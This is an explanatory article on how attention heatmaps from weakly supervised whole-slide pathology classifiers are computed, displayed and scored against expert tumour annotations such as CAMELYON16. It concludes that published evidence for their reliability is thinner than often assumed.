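# Attention heatmaps as explanations for pathologists, and the tumour tissue they miss

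## How a slide classifier produces an attention heatmap

An attention heatmap is a coloured overlay on a digital image of tissue. It shows how much weight an artificial-intelligence model gave to each small piece of the tissue when it classified the slide, usually with red for the highest weights and blue for the lowest. Researchers publish these maps with their models' results, and a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) may see one next to a model's answer, as an indication of what the answer is based on. Whether the map reliably indicates this depends on how the model computes the weights. It does so in one intermediate step of its calculation, and the training data contain no correct values for them.

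### Slides, outlines and labels

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts a very thin section of tissue, mounts it on glass and stains it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then records the section as a whole-slide image, at about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, put the typical size at around 10 billion pixels. The tumour may fill most of the tissue or consist of a few dozen cells.

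One way to train a tumour detector is to give it thousands of slides on which experts have already outlined the tumour, but these outlines, or annotations, take a lot of time to make. In *Deep Learning Approach to Classify Cutaneous Melanoma in a Whole Slide Image*, pathologists took about 15 minutes a slide to draw coarse outlines of a skin cancer. For the lung cancers in *Comparative analysis of machine learning approaches to classify tumor mutation burden*, a research scientist spent about an hour on each slide and the reviewing pathologists about 20 minutes more, and they did not try to mark all of the tumour. More detailed labels take longer. Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, estimated that labelling their pancreatic tumour slides square by square would take more than 7,100 hours, while rough outlines at low magnification took about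 20 hours. The womb biopsies in *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies* can be awkward to outline because they sometimes arrive as a very large number of small fragments, and somebody would have to trace each one separately.

Developers can take slide-level labels from the diagnoses in hospitals' existing pathology reports, which is cheaper than having someone mark where the tumour is. A slide-level label gives a single answer for the whole slide, such as "contains metastasis". The usual way to train on such labels is multiple instance learning (MIL), which treats a slide as a set of small squares. In its original form, MIL assumes that the set is positive if at least one square is positive and negative otherwise, so training doesn't require knowing which squares are positive.

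### From tiles to a prediction

Software first separates the tissue from the bare glass, often by colour saturation, and cuts the tissue into square tiles, commonly 256 by 256 pixels. At 20× magnification, a tile of that size covers about an eighth of a millimetre on each side. *TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) reports about 8,800 tiles per slide for one set of lymph-node slides. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 41,802 tiles per slide for lymph nodes at 40×.

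A tile encoder then turns each tile into a list of numbers, written h_i for tile number i. Around 2020 the usual encoder was ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs, which reduced a tile to 1,024 numbers. Pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, have since replaced it. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) use two of them, UNI2 and Virchow2, in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. Developers often freeze the encoder, so a tile's numbers stay the same whatever task the rest of the model is trained for. The heatmap covers only what happens after this stage, so it can show that a tile received a high attention weight but not which cells inside the tile were responsible.

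Next, a small network computes a score z_i for each tile from that tile's numbers alone. It has no access to the neighbouring tiles or to the tile's place on the slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, who introduced the method, used the score w · tanh(V h_i), in which V and w hold numbers that training adjusts and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Scores can be positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into attention weights:

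a_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one, so that a_i is the share tile i receives. The model then forms a weighted average of all the tiles' numbers:

h = sum_i a_i h_i

This one list, h, represents the entire slide. A final layer, the classifier, turns h into a probability, such as a 97% chance that the slide contains metastasis.

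During training, the computer compares that probability with the slide-level label and adjusts the scoring network and the classifier together to reduce the error. No step compares the weights with the position of the tumour, so they end up as whatever values helped to get the slide labels right. Training therefore doesn't guarantee high weights on tumour, though it is reasonable to hope for them, since tumour is what separates positive slides from negative ones. Ilse and colleagues describe the ideal as a positive slide on which the tiles that make it positive have the high weights.

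A weight sets only how much a tile contributes to the average. Whether the tile counts towards "metastasis" or against it depends on the tile's numbers and on the classifier, so a tile with a high weight may do either.

### Four tiles, and how the colours are chosen

Suppose a slide has four tiles. A and B contain tumour, C and D contain normal lymph node, and the scoring network gives them scores of 4, 2, −3 and −3. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.39, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 62.1. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the tile's weight.

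| Tile | Tissue | Score | Attention weight | Place on a scale stretched from lowest to highest | Attention weight if A is taken out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tumour | 4 | 0.88 | 1 | – |
| B | tumour | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| C | normal | −3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.007 |
| D | normal | −3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.007 |

The scoring network separates tumour from normal tissue cleanly, scoring tumour tile B five points above normal tile C and only two below tumour tile A. After the softmax, that two-point gap gives A about 7.4 times the weight of B. Ilse and colleagues coloured their maps by rescaling the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On that scale B is at 0.13, close to the colour of normal tissue, so a pathologist would see tile A as bright and tile B as almost blank.

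Stretching also hides how much of the slide's average comes from the tumour. If we replace C and D with 8,798 normal tiles, all scored −3, the slide becomes the size of a real one. A's weight falls to 0.11 and B's to 0.015. Each normal tile has a weight of only a ten-thousandth, but together they make up 88% of the average. The stretched map is unchanged, with A at 1, B at 0.13 and everything else at 0, even though the tumour's share of the average has fallen from nearly all to an eighth.

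Lu and colleagues, whose system is called CLAM, colour their maps differently. They take the raw scores, before the softmax, and colour each tile by its percentile within the slide, from blue at the bottom to red at the top. On the slide with 8,800 tiles, tumour tile B has the second-highest score, so it would be deep red instead of nearly blank, even though the model and scores are the same. The drawback of percentiles is that they spread the colours evenly whatever the slide contains. Unless many scores tie, about 880 of the 8,800 tiles fall in the reddest tenth of the scale, whether the slide has a five-tile tumour or none. Lu and colleagues also let the tiles overlap by up to 95% and average the scores, which gives their maps smooth edges that can look like a drawn boundary. They warn against expecting pixel-perfect outlines, since the scores are only relative.

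Some coloured maps in pathology software show the estimated probability of cancer rather than attention. The commercial tool tested in *AI for pathologists* colours lymph nodes this way, with red for high probability, orange for intermediate and yellow for low. A probability of 0.9 is meant to mean the same thing on any slide, but the meaning of an attention weight depends on the number of tiles. A weight of 0.01 is far below the average on a slide with four tiles and 88 times the average on a slide with 8,800.

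### Running the model on fewer tiles

The two formulas work for any number of tiles. The weights sum to one whether there are four tiles or forty thousand, and the average h always has the same length. Lu and colleagues relied on this when they ran models trained on large surgical specimens on lung needle biopsies without changing them. The biopsies averaged 820 tiles each, compared with 24,714 for surgical lung slides from their own hospital.

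The same property lets a researcher remove chosen tiles from the set, run the model again and measure how the prediction changes. This removal test needs no expert annotation. In the last column of the table, A has been removed and B's weight has risen from 0.12 to 0.99, although B's tissue and score are unchanged. A model that loses its most heavily weighted tile may therefore give almost the same answer as before, because the weight shifts to the next tumour tile.

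### CLAM, TransMIL and maps from several layers

Ilse and colleagues' tissue experiments used small images, 58 of breast and 100 of colon, rather than whole slides. CLAM, published as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2021, applied the method to whole slides and provided free software for the steps from tissue detection to heatmap. It computes a separate set of weights for each possible diagnosis and normally displays the set for the predicted one. During training, the network also learns to tell apart the eight most heavily and eight most lightly weighted tiles of each slide, which serve as provisional examples of positive and negative tissue. These provisional labels come from the attention scores, so they are not an independent check on those scores.

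TransMIL, from 2021, changed the calculation more deeply. It argued that pathologists judge an area partly by its surroundings, whereas the basic model scores every tile in isolation. TransMIL is a transformer, a type of network built from self-attention layers, and it has two of them. Each layer calculates how much every tile should draw on every other tile, then replaces each tile's numbers with a mixture weighted accordingly. An extra entry called the class token, which corresponds to no tissue, gathers information from the tiles, and the classifier uses only that token. For 8,800 tiles, a full table of pairs would have about 77 million entries per layer, so the model computes an approximation.

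A transformer of this kind has no single list of weights to colour, so whoever makes the heatmap has to combine weights from its layers, for instance by multiplying the layers' attention tables together and keeping the class token's row. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also use a combined map for their transformer models. After the first layer, each tile's numbers include information from other tiles, so a tile's weight no longer reflects that piece of tissue alone. A red square on a transformer's map therefore represents a different quantity from a red square on a basic attention model's map, even if the two maps look alike.

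### CAMELYON16

To check these maps against the tumour, researchers need slides on which someone has outlined it. Much of the work uses CAMELYON16, a public collection made for a 2016 competition. It has 399 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals, and Litjens and colleagues list 240 without metastases and 159 with them. These are sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that fluid from the tumour area reaches and so the most likely place for cancer that has begun to spread. A laboratory technician and a doctoral student drew the outlines with the help of neighbouring sections stained for the protein cytokeratin, which makes cancer cells easy to see in a lymph node. One of two breast pathologists then inspected each outline.

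Pathologists classify these deposits by size, which matters for both treatment and heatmaps. A macrometastasis is larger than 2 mm. A micrometastasis is larger than 0.2 mm or has more than 200 cells, but does not exceed 2 mm. Anything smaller, down to a single cell, counts as isolated tumour cells, and a patient with only these in the nodes has stage N0(i+), which counts as node-negative. At 20×, a round 2 mm deposit is about 16 tiles wide and covers about 190 tiles, around 2% of an average slide. A cluster of isolated tumour cells is less than two tiles wide.

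Tumour covers less than 10% of the area of CAMELYON16's positive slides on average, according to Shao and colleagues. They compared ways of combining tiles by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A plain average of all tiles scored 0.46 because normal tissue outweighed the tumour, while using only the strongest tile scored 0.86 and basic attention 0.88. When the task was to tell two types of lung cancer apart, on slides where tumour covers more than 80% of the area, the plain average scored 0.84 and attention 0.87. These results are from 2021 and used an encoder trained on photographs, and pathology encoders have since improved on them. But the contrast explains why lymph nodes became the standard test for attention, since the weighting of tiles matters much more when tumour is sparse.

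The outlines are good but not perfect. Some slides carry two consecutive sections of the same node, of which the annotators outlined only one, and Litjens and colleagues flag 15 slides that may contain unmarked tumour. Everything outside an outline usually counts as normal tissue, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted unmarked tumour would be scored as wrong there. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis*, rechecked CAMELYON16 and its larger successor CAMELYON17, found wrong labels and outlines, and removed 49 of the 1,399 slides. Their corrected CAMELYON16 has 386 slides, eight of which contain only isolated tumour cells, a category that the original organisers had meant to leave out. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) uses the corrected collection, known as Camelyon+, and counts isolated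 tumour cells as positive despite their N0(i+) stage. Such choices determine how many very small areas of tumour a model has to detect and its heatmap has to show.

### What people conclude from a heatmap

Ilse and colleagues wanted doctors to receive the regions of interest along with the diagnosis, and Lu and colleagues suggested the maps as a visual aid for second opinions. People have since come to treat the maps more like proof. Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, write that attention-based MIL dominates partly because people use its maps as clinical evidence that a model is interpretable. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues write that people commonly use the maps to confirm that a model relies on tissue an expert would recognise and to discover tissue patterns that nobody had linked to a disease before.

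Clinical use of heatmaps relies on reasoning that people seldom write out. A pathologist sees red on the tumour, concludes that the model found the tumour, and trusts its answer more. This reasoning contains four claims, and each can fail even when the ones before it hold.

1. The highlighted tissue is tumour.
2. All the tumour is highlighted. Tile B is a small example of how this can go wrong in a model that scores every tile sensibly.
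3. The highlighted tissue produced the prediction. A large weight does not settle this, because a heavy tile can push the answer either way or hardly move it.
4. A pathologist who sees the map can therefore judge when to rely on the model and when to overrule it.

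## How a heatmap is compared with an expert's annotation

Researchers check the first two of these claims, that the red tissue is tumour and that no tumour stays blue, by comparing the heatmap with an expert's judgement of the same tissue. They can do this in several ways, and the same map can do very well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a slide might have 10,000 tiles, 400 of which contain tumour. A researcher highlights the 1% of tiles with the highest attention weights, and 95 of those 100 tiles lie inside the expert's outline. The map looks right because nearly everything red is tumour, but the other 305 tumour tiles, about three quarters of the tumour, are not highlighted.

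### Looking at maps and rating tiles

The least formal method is for a pathologist to look at a few finished maps. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (Li and Su, 2026) prints four cases and reports that pathologists reviewed and confirmed what the maps show. The journal version, *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes its four cases as selected and adds that they are not an estimate of how reliable the maps are across the whole collection. It is easy to find four good maps among a hundred slides even if most of the maps are poor.

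Looking only at slides that the model classified correctly has a similar effect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, trained a network to find stomach cancer in lymph nodes. They set their maps beside sections stained to show cancer cells, and write that the maps were equally good on all 263 nodes that the model correctly called positive. The model missed another 32 positive nodes, and these are where one would most expect a map to leave tumour dark. (Their maps are class activation maps, which don't come from attention weights, but the selection problem is the same.)

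In a stricter method, the pathologist does not see the map, so its colours cannot influence the answers. The researcher cuts out the most heavily attended tiles, mixes them with tiles that received little attention, and asks the pathologist to name the tissue in each one. On the 10,000-tile slide, the pathologist would call 95 of the top 100 tiles tumour. If the mix also held 100 dark tiles drawn at random, about three of them would contain tumour. At that rate, the slide's 9,900 dark tiles would include about 300 tumour tiles, three times as many as the map highlights. A study that tests only the top tiles would miss them.

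If the tumour has been outlined, a computer can do the same check on the top tiles. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) tests whether the K tiles with the highest attention fall inside the annotated tumour, and its illustration marks 20 tiles. Twenty correct tiles would cover only 5% of the tumour in the example. If a slide has only four tumour tiles, at least 16 of the 20 must fall outside the tumour, however good the model is.

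### Counting tiles

To score a whole map, the researcher picks a threshold, treats every tile above it as highlighted and compares the highlighted tiles with the annotated ones. Precision is the share of highlighted tiles that are tumour, here 95/100 = 0.95. Coverage is the share of tumour tiles that the map highlights, 95/400 = 0.24. Two other measures combine these:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (highlighted + tumour) = 190/500 = 0.38

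Intersection over union (IoU) = overlap / (tiles in either set) = 95/405 = 0.23

Dice and IoU give the same information about a single map, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but Dice is the larger number unless both are 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues report an IoU of 0.59, which on a single slide would be a Dice of 0.74, so a reader has to know which measure a paper uses. Neither measure distinguishes a map that misses tumour from one that also highlights normal tissue. If a second map highlighted all 400 tumour tiles and 1,305 normal ones, its Dice would also be 0.38. That map would mostly waste a pathologist's time, whereas the first could lead them to overlook tumour.

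The scores also depend on the threshold. Suppose that the 400 highest-weighted tiles on this slide include 300 tumour tiles and the highest 1,000 include 380. Specificity, in the last column, is the share of normal tiles that are not highlighted.

| Tiles highlighted | Tumour tiles among them | Precision | Coverage | Dice | IoU | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
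| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.999 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.935 |

Every row uses the same model and weights, but the second row looks best if a paper reports only precision, and the last looks best if it reports only coverage. Specificity is nearly useless here, because 96% of the tiles are normal and a blank map scores a perfect 1.

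Tile-level AUC is the chance that a random tumour tile has a higher weight than a random normal tile. It needs no threshold, so it is a fair test of the ranking, but a reader can't infer the visible map from it. The AUC is above 0.999 if the 305 dark tumour tiles come straight after the top 100 in the ranking, and 0.62 if they are scattered at random among the dark tiles. With the threshold at 1%, the map has the same precision and coverage in both cases.

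### Counting deposits

A pathologist searching a lymph node wants to find every separate deposit of tumour, but may not need the heatmap to cover each one completely. The CAMELYON16 competition therefore used a lesion-level score called FROC (free-response receiver operating characteristic). In the version Li and Su describe, each group of adjoining highlighted tiles counts as one candidate, which is correct if its highest-scoring tile lies inside annotated tumour and a false positive otherwise. The researcher varies the threshold, records the share of deposits found at different numbers of false positives per slide, and averages those shares.

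A deposit therefore counts as found even if most of it is dark. If the 400 tumour tiles in the example form one deposit and the hottest tile lies inside it, the whole deposit counts as found. FROC can also reveal misses that barely lower the Dice score. Suppose a slide has one deposit of 390 tiles and another of 10, and the map highlights all of the large one and nothing else. Dice is 0.99, but FROC counts only one of the two deposits as found.

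The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. On CAMELYON16, Li and colleagues found that the basic attention model had a Dice of 0.412 and a FROC score of 0.395, while TransMIL had a Dice of 0.103 and a FROC score of 0.487. TransMIL was therefore better at locating deposits but much worse at covering them. TransMIL also had higher specificity (0.999 against 0.985), which Li and Su give as a reason not to rely on specificity alone. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports similar scores for the basic model, a Dice of 0.421 and a FROC score of 0.398, so that model's result is probably not due to chance.

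Even two FROC scores may not be comparable. The official competition score averages sensitivity at six false-positive rates, from a quarter to eight per slide. Li and colleagues add a seventh, stricter rate of one eighth, which tends to lower the average. They also count a tile as tumour if at least 1% of its area lies inside the expert's outline. A round 2 mm deposit then has about 220 tumour tiles, compared with about 160 if tiles had to lie wholly inside.

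Dice also works poorly on tumour-free slides, where it is zero if the map highlights anything and undefined if it highlights nothing. Ye and colleagues therefore report Dice on slides with cancer and specificity on normal ones.

### How display choices change the picture

An expert's outline gives a yes or no for each point on the slide, while a heatmap gives a number, so whoever compares them has to choose a scale and a cut-off. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), which maps evidence inside individual tiles, converts the values to percentile ranks and draws the same map at several thresholds, and the highlighted area changes with each threshold.

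The choice of scale matters most when a slide has no tumour. The table below repeats the four-tile slide from the previous section and adds a tumour-free slide whose tiles, E to H, have almost equal scores. A tile's percentile is its rank, counted from the lowest score, divided by the number of tiles.

| Tile | Tissue | Score | Attention weight | Stretched from lowest to highest | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
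| A | tumour | 4 | 0.88 | 1 | 100 |
| B | tumour | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 75 |
| C and D | normal | −3 | 0.001 | 0 | 50 or below |
| E | normal | −3.0 | 0.29 | 1 | 100 |
| F | normal | −3.1 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 75 |
| G | normal | −3.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 50 |
| H | normal | −3.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 25 |

Percentile ranks make tumour tile B look hot, but they give normal tiles E and F the same colours as tumour tiles A and B. Stretching also turns E fully red, although its weight is barely above the 0.25 that each tile would get if attention were spread equally. No single cut-off on the stretched scale works for both slides. A cut-off of 0.1 highlights both tumour tiles but also three of the four tiles on the tumour-free slide. A cut-off of 0.5 misses B and still highlights E and F.

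Real slides show the same effects. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that stretched attention maps always had strong false-positive regions on tumour-free CAMELYON16 slides. In *Exploiting Label-Independent Regularization from Spatial Dependencies for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026), one of the 1,739 tiles on a tumour-free slide held 91.3% of the attention. A stretched map would show that tile as a single red square on blue, whereas a percentile map would put about 174 tiles in the reddest tenth, so a viewer could not tell that one tile dominated the average.

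Colouring the raw scores on one fixed scale for all slides would keep E to H blue. But adding the same amount to every score on a slide leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so training doesn't push the scores on different slides towards a common zero. A score of 2 may therefore mean different things on different slides.

Smoothing changes the map again. If each tile takes the average of itself and its eight neighbours, a lone hot tile fades from 1 to 0.11, so a cluster of isolated tumour cells can disappear. A lone dark tile inside a hot area rises from 0 to 0.89, which hides a gap. Overlapping tiles have a similar effect. *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (2020) uses overlaps of up to 90% and averages the overlapping scores. At 90% in both directions, about 100 tiles contribute to each point's colour. Li and Su apply no smoothing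 and remove only the tiles without tissue, so that their maps stay close to the model's scores.

The colour key can also mislead. Lu and colleagues describe red as "positive evidence" and blue as "negative evidence", but a tile with a high attention weight may count against the predicted diagnosis.

### The outline as a reference

Errors in the annotation can also lower a map's score. Coarse outlines include the connective tissue, vessels and fat between groups of tumour cells. If an outline encloses 400 tiles and only 300 of them contain tumour, a map that highlights exactly those 300 has a coverage of 0.75 and a Dice of 0.86. If the map highlights tumour that the expert left unmarked, its precision falls instead.

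Pathologists also disagree about whether tissue contains cancer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, four pathologists judged whether each of 1,156 lymph nodes contained cancer, and failed to reach consensus on 48. The team had those 48 stained further, and the most experienced of the four then made the final decision. Drawing a tumour's boundary leaves more room for disagreement than giving a yes-or-no answer for a whole node. The pathologists also didn't try to mark every small metastasis, so coverage measured against their marks would mean little. The team computed its overlap scores on just five slides with detailed outlines.

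Many outlines don't show how far two pathologists would differ if they drew separately, because the second expert corrects the first one's drawing instead of making a new one. In *Automatic detection of squamous cell carcinoma metastasis in esophageal lymph nodes*, for example, the second pathologist corrected errors and looked for missed metastases.

CAMELYON16's annotations contained errors despite its checks. The organisers looked for slides on which the best competing algorithms disagreed with the reference, and corrected three of the 1,399 slides in the combined CAMELYON collection. *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much more extensive review, which found many inaccurate outlines, missed areas of cancer and positive slides with no outline. The reviewers removed 49 slides,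 of which 26 showed the effects of treatment, such as dead or scarred tissue, and 12 were partly blurred. Removing them gives a cleaner test, but a model used in a hospital will be given such slides. Corrections can also change the size category. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* lists three slides that went from macrometastasis to micrometastasis.

Most outlines mark only tumour, so they don't show whether a false positive is, for example, a fold in the tissue or a cluster of immune cells. For *Pixel-level annotations of context region for trustworthy diagnosis*, doctors also labelled the other tissue and the artefacts on 73 CAMELYON16 training slides, and pathologists verified their work. Researchers can use labels like these to identify what a heatmap highlights outside the tumour.

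### Predictions that nobody can outline

All these comparisons assume that tumour is the right thing to highlight. That assumption is reasonable for models that detect metastases, but many others predict a mutation, a protein or a patient's survival, and no expert can draw the correct region for those.

In *Prediction of HER2 Status Based on Deep Learning in H&E-Stained Histopathology Images*, Jiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained CLAM to predict whether bladder cancers had high levels of HER2, a protein that some drugs target. Pathologists can't see HER2 levels on an H&E slide. The model gave more attention to the tumour than to the surrounding tissue, and the team took this as a sign that the tumour held more of the predictive information. But every patient had bladder cancer, so attention to tumour can't separate HER2-positive slides from negative ones. On the 21 test slides, the model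 detected only 56% of the positive cases.

For other predictions, a model may be right to attend to tissue outside the tumour. Li and Su list clusters of immune cells among the features that prognosis often reflects. A survival model that relied on them could be correct even if its heatmap overlapped poorly with an outline of the tumour. *The Next Layer* (2025) partly allows for this. Pathologists marked seven kinds of tissue, including immune cells, vessels and dead tissue, on 300 lung cancer slides, so the researchers could measure how much attention each kind received.

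Another approach compares two maps with each other. In *A multi-task deep learning framework for simultaneous prediction of microsatellite instability*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) predicted two related properties of stomach cancers, a DNA-repair defect and the number of mutations. The attention maps for the two highlighted similar regions, which the team presented as a biological insight and as support for the model's design. However, the two predictions share most of the attention network and differ only in its last set of weights, so some of the agreement is built into the model. A removal test would be needed to check whether the shared regions matter to either prediction.

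## Evidence that highlighted tissue is diagnostic tissue

The best argument for attention heatmaps is that the model is trained without tumour locations, so the red tiles could in principle fall on fat, folds or ink. If they fall on tumour in slides outside its training set, the model has very probably learned to recognise something about tumour. Researchers have reported this kind of agreement between heatmaps and tumour for bowel cancer, lung cancer and metastases from several organs. Most of those reports rely on someone inspecting a few maps, though, and the studies that score a whole set of slides report much more modest results.

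### Pathologists' verdicts on individual maps

Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, trained an attention model on bowel slides from northern Israel. They tested it on 1,349 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and it reached a slide-level AUC of 0.97. They showed some of the heatmaps to pathologists and concluded that the maps were very accurate. They call computing overlap measures "unfeasible" and instead print three maps beside slides with hand-drawn tumour outlines. They report that attention was high on the tumour and low on healthy bowel lining, muscle and fat.

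The pathologists assessed finished maps with the colours visible, and the team doesn't report how many they reviewed or faulted. The maps are also coarse. The model works at 4 micrometres per pixel, which makes each tile about a millimetre wide, and the smooth contours come from overlapping tiles and a blurring filter. Such maps can show which part of a specimen contains a large tumour, but they can't locate its edge precisely.

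A blinded comparison is stronger evidence, and de Alencar, Alves and colleagues (2025) made one in *Machine Learning Models Using General and Tissue-Specific Feature Extractors for Accurate Subtyping*. Their model, a modified version of CLAM, sorts lung biopsies into three kinds of cancer and benign tissue. A specialist in chest pathology who had not seen the model's output outlined the tumour on two randomly chosen slides. The team then compared the outlines by eye with heatmaps from three versions of the model, each with a different tile encoder.

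With an encoder trained only on lung tissue, the map followed the pathologist's outline closely. An encoder trained on many organs gave a slightly broader map, which covered a little more of the tumour but also some tissue that the pathologist had not marked. With a ResNet trained on everyday photographs, the model produced no map for one slide, a biopsy, and a weaker match for the other, a surgical specimen. Diagnosis was also better with the lung encoder, which had an AUC for adenocarcinoma of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the ResNet. A better encoder may well improve the map too, but two slides are weak evidence, and the study gives no overlap figures. All 79 test slides were biopsies, so the surgical specimen must have come from outside the test set.

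*Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 662 lymph-node slides from patients with seven types of cancer, plus 402 and 301 slides from two other hospitals. Its heatmap figure shows four slides on which pathologists outlined the metastases: one with a macrometastasis, two with micrometastases and one with only isolated tumour cells. The team compared maps from TransMIL, from a newer model called MambaMIL and from their own extension of MambaMIL. This comparison was also visual, and they write that their own maps gave the most attention to the metastases and the least to everything else.

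The three studies tested their models on nearly 3,000 slides in total and printed heatmaps beside outlines for nine of them. Only de Alencar and colleagues report randomly choosing which slides to show.

Heatmap comparisons in papers that introduce a new model need particular care. *CAMIL* (Fourkioti, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes TransMIL's attention as spreading beyond the tumour into the surrounding normal tissue, while Ye and colleagues write that TransMIL focuses on only part of the tumour. Both papers present a competitor to TransMIL and base their descriptions on example slides, and both descriptions may be accurate for the slides shown. Ye and colleagues also found that TransMIL's map of one tumour slide never settled during training, so a printed map depends partly on when training stopped. *SAC-MIL* (2025) infers a low false-positive rate and high precision from the look of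 its maps, although both can be measured.

### Large tumours make agreement easy

A good-looking map proves less when tumour fills more of the slide. In the Israeli collection that Socolovsky and colleagues used for training, tumour dominated 53% of the slides and was mixed with normal tissue on another 29%. If tumour fills 70% of a slide, a map that coloured tiles red at random would have a precision of 0.70, meaning that 70% of the red tiles would be tumour. On the lung cancer slides that Shao and colleagues used, where tumour covers more than 80% of the area, the precision of random colouring would be above 0.80. On a lymph-node slide with 400 tumour tiles among 10,000, it would be only 0.04.

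Red tiles on a large bowel tumour are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The evidence is stronger if the map also leaves the remaining normal tissue blue, as Socolovsky and colleagues report for their examples. In a lymph node, red tiles on a 2 mm deposit are very hard to attribute to chance, which is the main reason to give more weight to results from CAMELYON16.

### Overlap scores on CAMELYON16

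Fourkioti and colleagues compared seven models, all trained on slide-level labels alone, with the expert outlines in CAMELYON16. They counted a tile as tumour if at least 20% of it was annotated as tumour, and as highlighted if its scaled score was above 0.5. They computed Dice on the slides with cancer and specificity on the normal ones.

Li and Su later published a similar table with newer models. They counted a tile as tumour if as little as 1% of it lay inside the outline, and chose each model's cut-off on separate validation slides. They say they used UNI, a pathology foundation model, as the encoder for all methods. Fourkioti and colleagues used a much smaller network, which they had first trained on unlabelled tissue tiles.

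| Model | Dice (Fourkioti and colleagues) | Specificity (Fourkioti and colleagues) | Dice (Li and Su) | Specificity (Li and Su) | FROC (Li and Su) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attention | – | – | 0.412 | 0.985 | 0.395 |
| CLAM, one set of weights | 0.459 | 0.987 | 0.459 | 0.987 | 0.426 |
| CLAM, one set per diagnosis | 0.406 | 0.573 | – | – | – |
| DSMIL | 0.259 | 0.863 | 0.259 | 0.863 | 0.451 |
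| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.999 | 0.103 | 0.999 | 0.487 |
| GTP | 0.418 | 0.851 | – | – | – |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.525 | 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.999 | 0.471 |
| CAMIL | 0.515 | 0.980 | – | – | – |
| 2DMambaMIL | – | – | 0.475 | 0.995 | 0.452 |
| MHIM-MIL | – | – | 0.548 | 0.992 | 0.482 |
| ResTopoMIL | – | – | 0.624 | 0.999 | 0.548 |

DSMIL weights each tile by its similarity to the most suspicious tile. GTP links the tiles in a graph. CAMIL, Fourkioti and colleagues' own model, adjusts each tile's attention based on its neighbours. DTFD-MIL splits a slide's tiles into smaller sets for training, and MHIM-MIL hides the easiest tiles. ResTopoMIL, which Li and Su introduce, and 2DMambaMIL both use each tile's position on the slide.

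Most of the Dice scores are clearly better than chance. Tumour covers less than 10% of the area of CAMELYON16's positive slides on average, so a map that coloured everything red would have an average Dice of at most 0.18. Basic attention and CLAM score more than twice that, although their training included no information about location. This is the strongest evidence for the first claim. TransMIL is the exception, since its score of 0.103 is about what an entirely red map would get if tumour covered 5% of the slide.

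Even so, the scores can't confirm that highlighted tissue is nearly always tumour, because neither table gives precision. On a single slide, a Dice of 0.459 could come from a map that highlights only tumour but covers about 30% of it, or from one that covers all the tumour when only about 30% of the highlighted tissue is tumour. The high specificities make the second case less likely for some models, but Fourkioti and colleagues measured specificity only on normal slides, and a model may behave differently on slides with cancer.

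A model that classifies slides well does not necessarily produce a good heatmap. In Fourkioti and colleagues' tests of seven models, TransMIL had the second-best slide-level AUC (0.950) but the lowest Dice score. The single-weight version of CLAM had a lower AUC (0.933), but its Dice score was more than four times TransMIL's.

### Repeated figures and missing tests

Four of the models appear in both halves of the table, and their Dice and specificity scores match to the third decimal, even though the two studies describe different encoders, definitions of a tumour tile and cut-offs. Even repeated runs of the same experiment would rarely agree so closely. Fourkioti and colleagues report a spread of 0.037 around CLAM's Dice of 0.459 and of 0.083 around DSMIL's 0.259. The simplest explanation is that the 2026 table reuses the 2023 figures. If so, those rows provide no evidence about attention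 maps built on a current foundation model.

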